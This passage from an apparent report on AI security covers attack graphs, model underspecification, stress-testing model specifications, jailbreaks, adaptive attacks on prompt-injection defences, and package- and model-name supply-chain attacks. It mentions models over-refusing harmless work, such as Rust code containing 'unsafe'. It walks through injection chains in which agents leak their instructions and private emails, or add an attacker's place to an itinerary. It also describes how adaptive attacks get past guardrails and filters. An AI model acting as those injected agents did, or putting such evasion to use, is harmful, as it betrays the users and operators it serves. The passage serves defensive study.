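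An attack graph records such shared steps. Red teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) calls tedious and error-prone. In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues presented a way to generate them automatically. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints their paper.

Their formal definition includes the states, the steps between them, and which states are starting points and which mean the attacker has succeeded. An attack is any path from a starting state to a successful one. To find these paths, they used a model checker, a program that tests whether a rule holds in every state a system can reach. A standard model checker stops at the first violation, so they modified one to return all of them.

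The test network had two machines behind a firewall, an alarm system and four possible attack steps. The rule was that no intruder should gain full control of the database machine without setting off the alarm. The model contained 91 yes-or-no values, which allow 2⁹¹ combinations, but only 101 were reachable. The program took about five seconds. For a larger version with two more machines, four more attack steps and 6,190 reachable states, it took two hours.

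The graph then helped to choose defences. Sheyner and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of steps whose removal stops every attack is NP-complete, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly. Finding a set with no unnecessary steps is much easier, though a smaller set may exist.

The Cascade study also calculated the intruder's chance of escaping detection, using arbitrarily chosen detection rates. The best plan, with a 0.2 chance of going unnoticed, was to take over the other machine first and attack the database machine from there, because nothing monitored the traffic between the two. Monitoring that traffic cut the chance to 0.025, while monitoring the database machine cut it only to 0.16.

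The 0.025 equals the chance of avoiding detection in a direct attack from outside (0.5 × 0.05), so the intruder's best response to the new monitor was apparently to change route. The whole graph matters because an estimate for one fixed chain, such as Cascade's 0.654, can't show how well a defence will work against an attacker who can change route.

Listing every state of a network soon becomes impractical. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) instead applies rules to separate facts, such as which programs a machine runs and which machines can connect to it. Each rule has preconditions and a consequence. For example, if a program has a flaw that outsiders can exploit, and the attacker can reach it over the network, then the attacker can run code with that program's privileges. This consequence becomes a new fact, which may satisfy a precondition of another rule.

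The rules describe general methods of attack, so a newly discovered flaw usually requires only a new fact. MulVAL could analyse networks of thousands of machines in seconds once it had the data. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found a way for an attacker to break the access policy, and the administrators fixed the problem. However, *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) still lists size as a weakness of most attack graphs.

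### Attack graphs for models and agents

MulVAL could not represent what a file is for. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* that changing a file of training data can affect a model's decisions well beyond the machine that stores the file. They extended MulVAL to cover such effects, using Uber's and Google's machine-learning platforms as their reference.

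Bitton and colleagues list 15 assets, from the store of raw data to the component that monitors the finished model, and 11 kinds of access an attacker might have. These kinds of access are much finer than Cascade's three grades. For example, they separate an attacker who sees only a model's decision from one who also sees its confidence score. They also separate access to raw data from access to the finished training set. A customer who files tickets at the furniture shop has limited access to the raw data but no access to the training set.

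*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) also extends MulVAL, to cover products in which several AI agents pass work to one another. Its facts record which agent takes input from users, which agents communicate, what tools each has and which model it runs on. The researchers built and attacked two test applications, a trip planner and an automatic email responder.

In the trip planner, the first agent accepted an instruction to consult a particular website and passed it on. The second agent read hidden text on that site, and the third added a place the attacker had chosen to the traveller's itinerary. Each agent trusted what the previous one had sent, so a missing input check at the start affected the final answer.

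Acting as an outsider, the attacker first sent test emails to the email responder. Only some received replies, so the attacker inferred that the application sorted messages before answering. A later email led the sorting agent to include its own instructions in its output, and the drafting agent sent them back in a reply. The attacker used this information to write another email that got the drafting agent to search the inbox and return details of private messages.

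This partly answers one objection to Cascade, because an attacker who doesn't know a product's design may be able to learn it from the product's responses. The attacker must also share a physical machine with the guardrail, and test emails don't help with that.

Gandhi and colleagues report that their graphs captured every attack they had demonstrated. Since they had written rules for those attacks, the result shows that the method can represent known attacks, but not that it would find one nobody had thought of. They leave larger applications to future work.

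Their risk scores also have weaknesses. The program multiplies the scores of a step's preconditions, which again assumes that they are independent. When several steps lead to the same goal, it takes the highest score, so two independent routes that each have a 50% chance of success score 0.5, although an attacker who can try both has a 75% chance. The success rates come from a new database of 44 records, based on three papers and the researchers' own attacks. A rate measured on one model in a laboratory may be quite wrong for an agent with different tools and filters.

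Other researchers take attack steps from reports of real incidents. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes Aurora, a system that converts such reports into a form that planning software can use. Aurora relies less on rules that researchers have written for their own examples, but it still depends on someone having reported the attack.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes Agent-BOM, a graph that combines an agent's tools and permissions with a record of its actions. The researchers tested it on OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send emails, store memories and exchange messages with other agents. They recreated attacks from earlier studies and traced paths through the resulting graph. An auditor can start from a suspicious event and follow its effects into later decisions, stored memories and other agents.

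That record could show a connection missing from the owner's map of the product, such as a note that one agent saved and another read a week later. But it only covers what has already happened, so an owner who wants to block an attack chain before anyone uses it still needs a graph of what the agents can do.

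## Two studies of behaviour that training and written rules leave open

To draw an attack graph, an owner needs to know what each component can do. Nobody can list everything a trained model can do, because its training data and written rules usually fit more than one behaviour. Researchers call this *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied it by training the same models repeatedly on the same data. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for it in the rules companies write for their language models.

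### Equal scores, different models

Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, examples they set aside at random before training. A high score shows that the model handles inputs like the ones it was trained on. After release, it will also receive inputs that differ from the training and test data, such as photos from a new kind of camera. This difference is called a *distribution shift*.

Formally, a predictor f takes an input X, such as a photo, and guesses its label Y. A loss function ℓ gives each guess a penalty. The predictor's *risk* on a distribution P is its average penalty on examples from P:

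R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Training selects one predictor from a large class F. Let F* contain every predictor whose risk on the training distribution is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ lowest risk + ε}

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This causes trouble when two members have nearly equal risk on P but very different risk on some other distribution Q. Held-out data can't separate them, so arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, determine which one the engineers get.

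Some failures on new inputs have a cause other than underspecification. In an underspecified case, a model without the fault would have scored just as well on held-out data. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on held-out photos.

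### Broken tables on concrete floors

Suppose the furniture shop trains a classifier to approve refunds by telling broken tables from intact ones in customers' photos. Staff took the training photos, with every broken table on the concrete floor of the returns bay and every intact one on the showroom carpet. Either the table's shape or the background is enough to tell the two groups apart in these photos, so the classifier can use either.

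On 100 held-out photos, half of them of broken tables, a classifier that uses shape and a classifier that uses background both score 100%. An engineer then swaps the backgrounds of 50 photos:

| Photo | Number | Correct using shape | Correct using background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken table on concrete | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Intact table on carpet | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Broken table on carpet | 25 | 25 | 0 |
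| Intact table on concrete | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| All photos | 100 | 100% | 50% |

Researchers also call F* a *Rashomon set*. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes near-optimal models that give different predictions from those that rely on different features. The shop's two possible classifiers rely on different features but always give the same answer on the original photos, so comparing those answers would not reveal the problem.

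The score of 50% depends on how many backgrounds the engineer swapped. If she swaps a share s of them, the background classifier's accuracy is 1 − s. A dishonest customer can make s equal to 1 by sending only photos of intact tables on concrete, all of which the classifier will get wrong. He doesn't need to know in advance how it works, because he can find out with one photo.

An attacker therefore looks for inputs on which the possible classifiers disagree. The shop's held-out photos contain no such inputs. The shop could have prevented this attack by photographing both kinds of table on both floors, but only if someone had noticed that the floor might matter.

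### What repeated training runs showed

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training several copies of a model that differed only in small details such as the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training. They checked that the copies scored almost equally on held-out data, then gave them *stress tests*, inputs designed to show how a model behaves under particular changes.

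One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The stress tests used the same test photos, artificially damaged at the strongest setting.

| Test photos | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
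| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photos as on the originals, and a copy's score on the originals was a poor predictor of its score on damaged photos. But every copy did badly on pixelated photos, so underspecification explains the differences between copies but not the fall from 76% to 20%. A larger model trained on far more images did much better on damaged photos on average, though its copies' scores still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

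Another experiment used BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained five copies from scratch, then made 20 versions of each by training it further to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on this task. The stress test used sentences about people in various jobs, in which the wording was enough to settle the answer. The researchers measured how closely each model's preferences followed the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy, so the models didn't need the stereotype to do the task well.

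Models that shared one of the five original copies also tended to resemble each other. A company that downloads a base model may therefore inherit tendencies from its random seed, which the company did not choose and does not know about.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy on shifted data closely follows ordinary test accuracy across many kinds of model and shift. This is compatible with D'Amour's results, because Miller's team compared a wide range of models, while D'Amour's compared copies with nearly the same accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is a good reason to choose a model that scores 90% over one that scores 60%, but it doesn't help in choosing between two that score 90%.

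Miller and colleagues also found a weaker link for some kinds of artificial image damage, so the ImageNet experiment may make the problem look larger than it usually is. When D'Amour's team instead tested the ResNet-50 copies on photos of everyday objects in unusual settings, the results varied only twice as much as on comparable ordinary photos.

Engineers can sometimes remove an unwanted behaviour without making the model less accurate. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and found that it relied partly on the time of day when staff ordered tests. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without those times predicted just as well on held-out records. Choosing what to remove still requires someone who knows how hospitals work. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another, since the copies' results on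 different tests were often nearly unrelated.

### Shifts chosen by an attacker

New cameras and hospital routines change a model's inputs by accident, but an attacker can choose the change that does the most damage. D'Amour and colleagues analysed this mathematically in a simplified neural network, using a small shift in the inputs constructed to harm one trained copy. That copy's expected error roughly tripled, while that of an independently trained copy hardly changed. Every copy was vulnerable to some shift, so retraining would change which shift is harmful but would not remove the vulnerability.

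Language models are far more complicated, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained to refuse harmful requests. If this pattern holds widely, a red team that clears one model can't assume that another copy is safe, even if only the training seed differs.

But Hughes and colleagues, also cited there, found in 2025 that jailbreak prompts rank similarly in difficulty across models, so an attacker can still expect some attacks to carry over. The attacker in the Cascade study would depend on this transfer if the target's weights were secret.

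Copies of larger models may also differ less from each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Models converged more reliably on common words than on rare ones, so the finding is only partly reassuring if attackers prefer unusual inputs.

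### Rules that conflict or run out

Companies also try to determine a model's behaviour with a *model specification*, or constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. They use it in training to decide which responses to reward. Suppose the furniture shop tells its assistant to settle complaints quickly and also to check every claim carefully. When a customer is in a hurry, the two rules conflict, and neither takes priority.

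Zhang and colleagues produced such conflicts on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models wrote requests that would force a choice between the values in each pair, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one example, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

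The process produced over 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were reasonably distinct. Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it. A language model then placed every answer on the scales for both values. The disagreement score D is the larger of the two standard deviations:

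D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Six models scoring 5 and six scoring 2 would just reach that threshold. A single outlier almost never would, because if eleven models gave identical scores, the twelfth would have to differ by the full six points of the scale. The measure therefore mostly identifies requests that split the models into groups.

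More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. That figure doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to be difficult.

They next compared the five OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's specification, then the only detailed one available to the public. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judges. An answer was flagged if most judges either found that it broke the rules or couldn't tell whether it did.

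| 1,000 scenarios from each group | At least one answer flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In a finer breakdown, all five answers were flagged in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. The last column matters most to the argument because, if a rule is clear and five models respond in very different ways, at least one response should be acceptable. When all five are flagged, Zhang and colleagues suspect a problem with the rule.

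They then read individual cases. In some, OpenAI's rules conflicted. The rules require the model both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid harm, so a request that might be either research or preparation for a crime has no clearly correct answer. In other cases, the rules lacked detail. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items for self-defence, but only some suggested safer ways for users to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer because the specification gave them no reason to prefer the helpful ones.

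### Why disagreement is not proof

Disagreement is evidence of a gap because models trained on unclear rules can more easily settle on different answers. However, even among the scenarios with the most disagreement, about 90% had at least one answer that passed. The score can help people choose which scenarios to read first, but it doesn't establish that a scenario exposes a gap.

Models also disagree for reasons unrelated to gaps. Different companies write different rules, so Claude and Grok may disagree only because each followed its own company's rules. Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate filter to Opus. Some larger models refused to write ordinary Rust code because the request included "unsafe", a standard term in that programming language.

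A model can also misread a clear rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared how models classified conversations under detailed written definitions of harm. In 93% of the cases where the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, Nano had flagged too much, often by matching harmful keywords and ignoring the exceptions that followed. Three leading models still produced 191 disagreements, some of which exposed gaps in the definitions, such as a conflict between a rule against slurs and an exception for educational material.

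The judges are another source of doubt. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of judges agreed on 72% of answers on average. They flagged about 40% of answers, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judges covered:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

This is only moderate agreement, and it affects the main result. If a flag from any one judge counts as a violation, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five answers fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The researchers treat the judges' disagreements as further evidence of unclear rules, which is reasonable for many of the examples they print, but unclear rules also make the count of violations less certain. In one example, the judges differed over whether a science course that leaves out evolution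 is inaccurate or merely incomplete.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) takes a more cautious view of a similar measure. It compares procedures for applying the same list of principles. These procedures can disagree without any of them being wrong, and the paper treats disagreement as a sign of how much the result depends on the procedure rather than the text.

Agreement also doesn't show that the rules are complete. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation of OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits, although the specification also asks for factual accuracy. A test based on disagreement would have missed the conflict between these two rules. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found the same problem in programming. When task descriptions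 lacked details, coding models often settled on one interpretation and repeated it in up to 25 attempts, even when it was wrong.

One remedy is to add decided cases to the rules, as courts do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends using human decisions from varied contexts and cultures to show what a principle such as "be just" requires. Scenarios with high disagreement would be good candidates for these decisions, though an attacker can always look for a case that nobody has decided.

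### An explanation from 2023

Training data and written rules leave different kinds of gap. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early account of jailbreaks, covers both. It proposes that safety training fails in two ways, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker writes a request in which refusing would conflict with the other aims. Zhang's scenarios create similar conflicts between written principles. Wei and colleagues tested whether the conflict mattered by reversing the instructions in one of their attacks. The reversed version failed on every prompt.

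*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model learns its abilities from a huge range of text, while safety training covers much less. Suppose every harmful request in the safety training is in plain English. The examples then fit both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in plain English". Only the first rule covers a harmful request in an unusual encoding, so the model's response to one is evidence of which rule it learned. Wei's team didn't retrain the models with different seeds, so they couldn't test whether other copies would have learned the broader rule.

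They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since replaced. Their prompts included 32 based on the companies' red-team work and 317 that GPT-4 generated, after they removed any that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without an attack. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the red teams. Any answer on the harmful topic counted as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

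Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because size doesn't remove a conflict between training aims and may widen the mismatch by giving a model new abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Later papers build on this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis, says the causes remain poorly understood, and refines it according to the kinds of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines whether attacks that a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, which would mean that safety training had covered the individual attacks but not their combination.

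The idea has also influenced defences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The paper treats very long inputs as a distribution shift that probes must withstand, because attackers already use such inputs.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A *static* test reuses a fixed set of known attacks. It has the same weakness as the shop's held-out photos, because many defences can block everything in the set and still differ on attacks outside it. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

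In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose whichever of three kinds of automated attack they thought most likely to work. They also ran an online contest with over 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Result under automated adaptive attack |
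|---|---|---|
| Extra or repeated instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% success against all three |
| Further training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% success against three, 71% against one |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% success against one; the other failed in every case |

The adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded far more often than static tests had suggested. For one defence based on further training, the reported attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, was 2%, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. One of the secret checks was slightly more effective when the attacker knew nothing about it, but the attack still succeeded 76% of the time.

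Most of the filters are guardrails that look for injected instructions. These attackers needed only text to get past them, whereas the Cascade study used a memory fault to get past its guardrail. Cascade's guardrail looked for harmful requests, so the results don't show that text alone would have got past it.

On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person in the contest succeeded on every task. A defence can therefore withstand an automated attack and still fail against human attackers. Because the comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of hundreds of people, it doesn't show that a typical red-teamer would beat the program.

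The rates also come from tests that assumed a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large amounts of computing power, and the attacks on filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a real product might hide. The benchmarks differed between defences, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop careless attackers with few resources.

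### Replies and newer results from 2026

Several studies in 2026 found the same gap in defences for AI agents. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small open model. Some of those that did best on static tests, including three from Nasr's study, let adaptive attacks succeed up to 50% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to defences that inspect a piece of text in isolation without checking whether the agent's action serves the user's task. The 50% figure is lower than most of Nasr's, but the models and attackers differed, so it isn't evidence that defences have improved.

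A low attack success rate on a static test may not be due to the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have scored well. Testers therefore need to report results both with and without the defence. They also need to measure how much ordinary work the defence blocks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine arrangements of defences to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The most encouraging result came from ordinary code outside the model, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

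If those attacks were independent attempts of one fixed kind, zero successes in 15,000 would put the true success rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. The calculation applies only to the attacker in the test, because a new attacker might try something different. Most agents also need more protection than a filter for secrets provides. Such a filter would not stop the furniture shop's assistant from approving a false refund, because the approval contains no secret.

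Other controls, such as the shop's rule that the assistant can email only the address on a customer's account, check an agent's actions instead of its words. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out how to test such controls on 97 tasks and 629 attack cases from AgentDojo. The attacker knows the rules and may try to forge the labels they depend on or persuade a person to approve an action. According to the paper, nobody yet knew in June 2026 whether these controls would withstand a strong adaptive attack.

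## Package and model names that point to the wrong thing

Controls outside the model, such as the rule about whom the furniture shop's assistant can email, are ordinary software, and much of it comes from strangers. Developers list the packages they need by name, and the build pipeline fetches whatever each name refers to from a *registry*, a public server such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A name is a weak dependency because someone outside the company controls what it points to. Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Installing a package can run its code, so a wrong package can do damage immediately.

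### How many packages an AI product needs

Pal, Rai and Nag, writing in Business Today in 2026, describe a typical AI stack of around 50 open-source projects that brings in about 12,000 packages and 400 million lines of code. They name no source, but after rounding, the figures match those in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), which reports 48 projects, 4,664 direct dependencies, 11,508 packages and 392 million lines. A direct dependency is one that a project lists itself. The package count also includes each package's own dependencies.

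Cesarano and Monperrus put the stack together themselves by listing the jobs in an AI system, such as training a model or searching documents, and asking a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept only projects whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source. The total therefore describes a plausible large system, and a small product like the shop's assistant would probably need far fewer packages. The count is too low for the 48 projects themselves, because it leaves out the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++, and software that loads only when a program runs, such as graphics drivers.

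The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they bring in contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many. When an operator chooses one of these projects, most of the names in its dependency tree are ones that nobody at the company typed.

### A public copy of a private package

PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training models, publishes nightly builds that contain its latest unfinished changes. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. According to PyTorch, the installer pip gave PyPI precedence over the project's server. Anyone who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the package from PyPI instead of PyTorch's own.

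Security researchers call this *dependency confusion*. The attacker only needed to find one name that PyTorch used on its own server and that nobody had claimed on PyPI. PyTorch's developers meant the name to refer to their own package, but pip installed the package with that name from PyPI if there was one.

The copied package collected login keys, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and environment variables, which often contain passwords. It sent this data out through DNS, as in the Salesforce case. The malicious program ran only when a user's code loaded the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default, so fewer people lost data than installed the package. PyTorch gives no figure for either group. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator later claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't confirm the deletion.

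PyTorch renamed the torchtriton dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. It could have done this earlier, because the researcher Alex Birsan had publicly described dependency confusion in 2021. Checking each private name against PyPI would have shown that anyone could register torchtriton.

### Names that coding models invent

The second form of the attack, known as *slopsquatting*, exploits package names that coding models invent rather than the names of real packages. A model recommends a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who has anticipated this registers the name. A developer who then follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's workings or the victim's systems, only a name that the model is likely to invent again.

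Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often this could happen in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. They took some package names from install commands in the output, but got most by asking each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names they collected, 19.7% were missing from the package registries' lists from January 2024. The missing share averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models and 21.7% for the 13 open ones.

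To find out whether the invented names were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and reran each ten times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Names that recur are more useful to an attacker, who has to register the name before the victim asks the model. In the study, 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in the output of only one model each.

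Those models are now old. In April 2026 Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. Earlier versions of his paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because he had counted some correct code as wrong. A Python program imports `yaml`, for example, but the package that provides it is PyYAML.

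Churilov concludes that the newer models invent names at about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is inexact because he took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen's team mostly asked the models for them. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates. His more troubling result is that all five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of all four companies.

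Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Giving the models retrieved information reduced the rate to 11.5%. Counting modules that come with Python as missing packages would have added 7.6 percentage points.

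Coding agents can look up a name before using it, but they don't always do so. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to find ten recent code repositories from their names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web in 31% of runs and invented an address in every run where it didn't search, but in none where it did. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and invented no addresses in 155 attempts. The models were unlikely to know such recent repositories from training, and they would probably make fewer errors with familiar ones.

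Checking that a package exists is most useful before an attacker registers an invented name. After that, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, the check will approve the name.

### Whether attackers register invented names

PhantomRaven is the most frequently cited case. In October 2025 Koi Security, which sells tools for vetting software, reported 126 malicious npm packages with over 86,000 total downloads. At least 80 were still active when the report appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*. Each package listed a dependency by web address instead of by name, so its npm page showed no dependencies and it looked harmless. During installation, npm fetched the malicious code from the attacker's server.

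Koi's report gives good evidence of the malware and how it was hidden, but much weaker evidence of where the package names came from. Koi says the attacker chose names that AI assistants invent, citing examples such as "unused-imports", a shortened form of the real package "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". A person who half-remembered the full name could make the same mistake. Other names on Koi's list resemble companies' internal packages, including several that begin with "gitlab", which fit dependency confusion better. Koi reports no test in which a model produced any of the 126 names. It also says that some victims installed the packages because an AI recommended them, but gives no evidence.

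Others have since repeated the claim as fact, including Jaushin Lee, who runs the security company Zentera Systems, in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*. The campaign has continued. VPN Central's *New PhantomRaven npm wave uses 88 malicious packages to steal developer secrets* relays a report by the company Endor Labs of a later wave, with 81 of its 88 packages still on npm at the time.

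Churilov's data offer a better, if modest, test. Of 2,282 names invented by the models in his study, people registered 25 within about six months. One of these packages carried malware, and npm removed it. He didn't inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers and defenders also register such names. Whoever published the malicious package may not have got its name from a model.

Churilov's list of the names that all five models invented was accidentally public during those months. People registered one of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. Publication therefore had no visible effect on registrations, but with so few names, he could have detected an effect only if it had raised the rate to about 10% or more.

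### Estimating one company's exposure

If a company's developers install packages on a coding model's advice without checking them, the expected number of malicious installs in a year is the product of four quantities. All the values below are assumptions, set close to published measurements where any exist.

| Input | Assumed value | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a year on a model's advice | 10,000 | None |
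| Share of names that the model invented | 4% | 3.6% to 5.0% of mentions (Churilov) |
| Share of invented names that recur reliably | 43% | Same name in ten out of ten repeats (Spracklen and colleagues) |
| Share of recurring names that attackers hold | 1% | About 1% registered by anyone in six months (Churilov) |

10,000 × 0.04 × 0.43 × 0.01 = 1.72

The company would expect between one and two malicious installs a year. The last input is the least certain. Churilov confirmed malware behind only one name in 2,282, or 0.044%. Using that figure lowers the estimate to 0.075 installs a year, or one in about 13 years. But attackers have a strong incentive to register the names that models invent most often, which would raise the estimate.

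The installs would also come in clusters, which the average doesn't show. Developers on one project tend to ask similar questions and get the same invented name, so the company might go years without an incident and then have several machines infected in a week.

In this example the model invents 400 names a year, and nearly all produce an error because nobody has registered them. The company could record those errors to replace the assumed 4% with its own measurement and to learn which invented names its developers request repeatedly.

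### Model publishers who have left

Developers download models by name too. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, identifies each model in the form Publisher/Model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deleted its account, its name became available again. Anyone could then register the name, upload a different model under the old title, and wait for programs that still used the old name to download it.

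If a publisher deletes its account, those programs first fail with an error, which might alert somebody. A transfer is harder to notice. When a company takes over another's models, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the programs load the stranger's model instead, with no interruption visible to users.

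Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed some models as verified although their publishers no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those publishers' names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it and, from there, limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the deployed service. They removed the code from both models afterwards.

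An attacker only had to list the models in each catalogue and check which publishers had gone. Google's verification mark was ambiguous because it covered a model that Google had once examined, while the name led to whatever its current holder had uploaded. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source repositories that referred to names anyone could claim. They don't say how many people still used those models, and they report no criminal use of the method.

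Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and blocks them from being deployed. This protects Vertex AI customers, but not developers whose own code loads a model from Hugging Face by its old name. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano considered the wider risk unresolved.

### Four ways to fix what a name means

Companies can pin versions, check hashes, check signatures or reserve names. How well each works depends on the form of the attack:

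| Control | Copied private package | Invented package | Re-registered model publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
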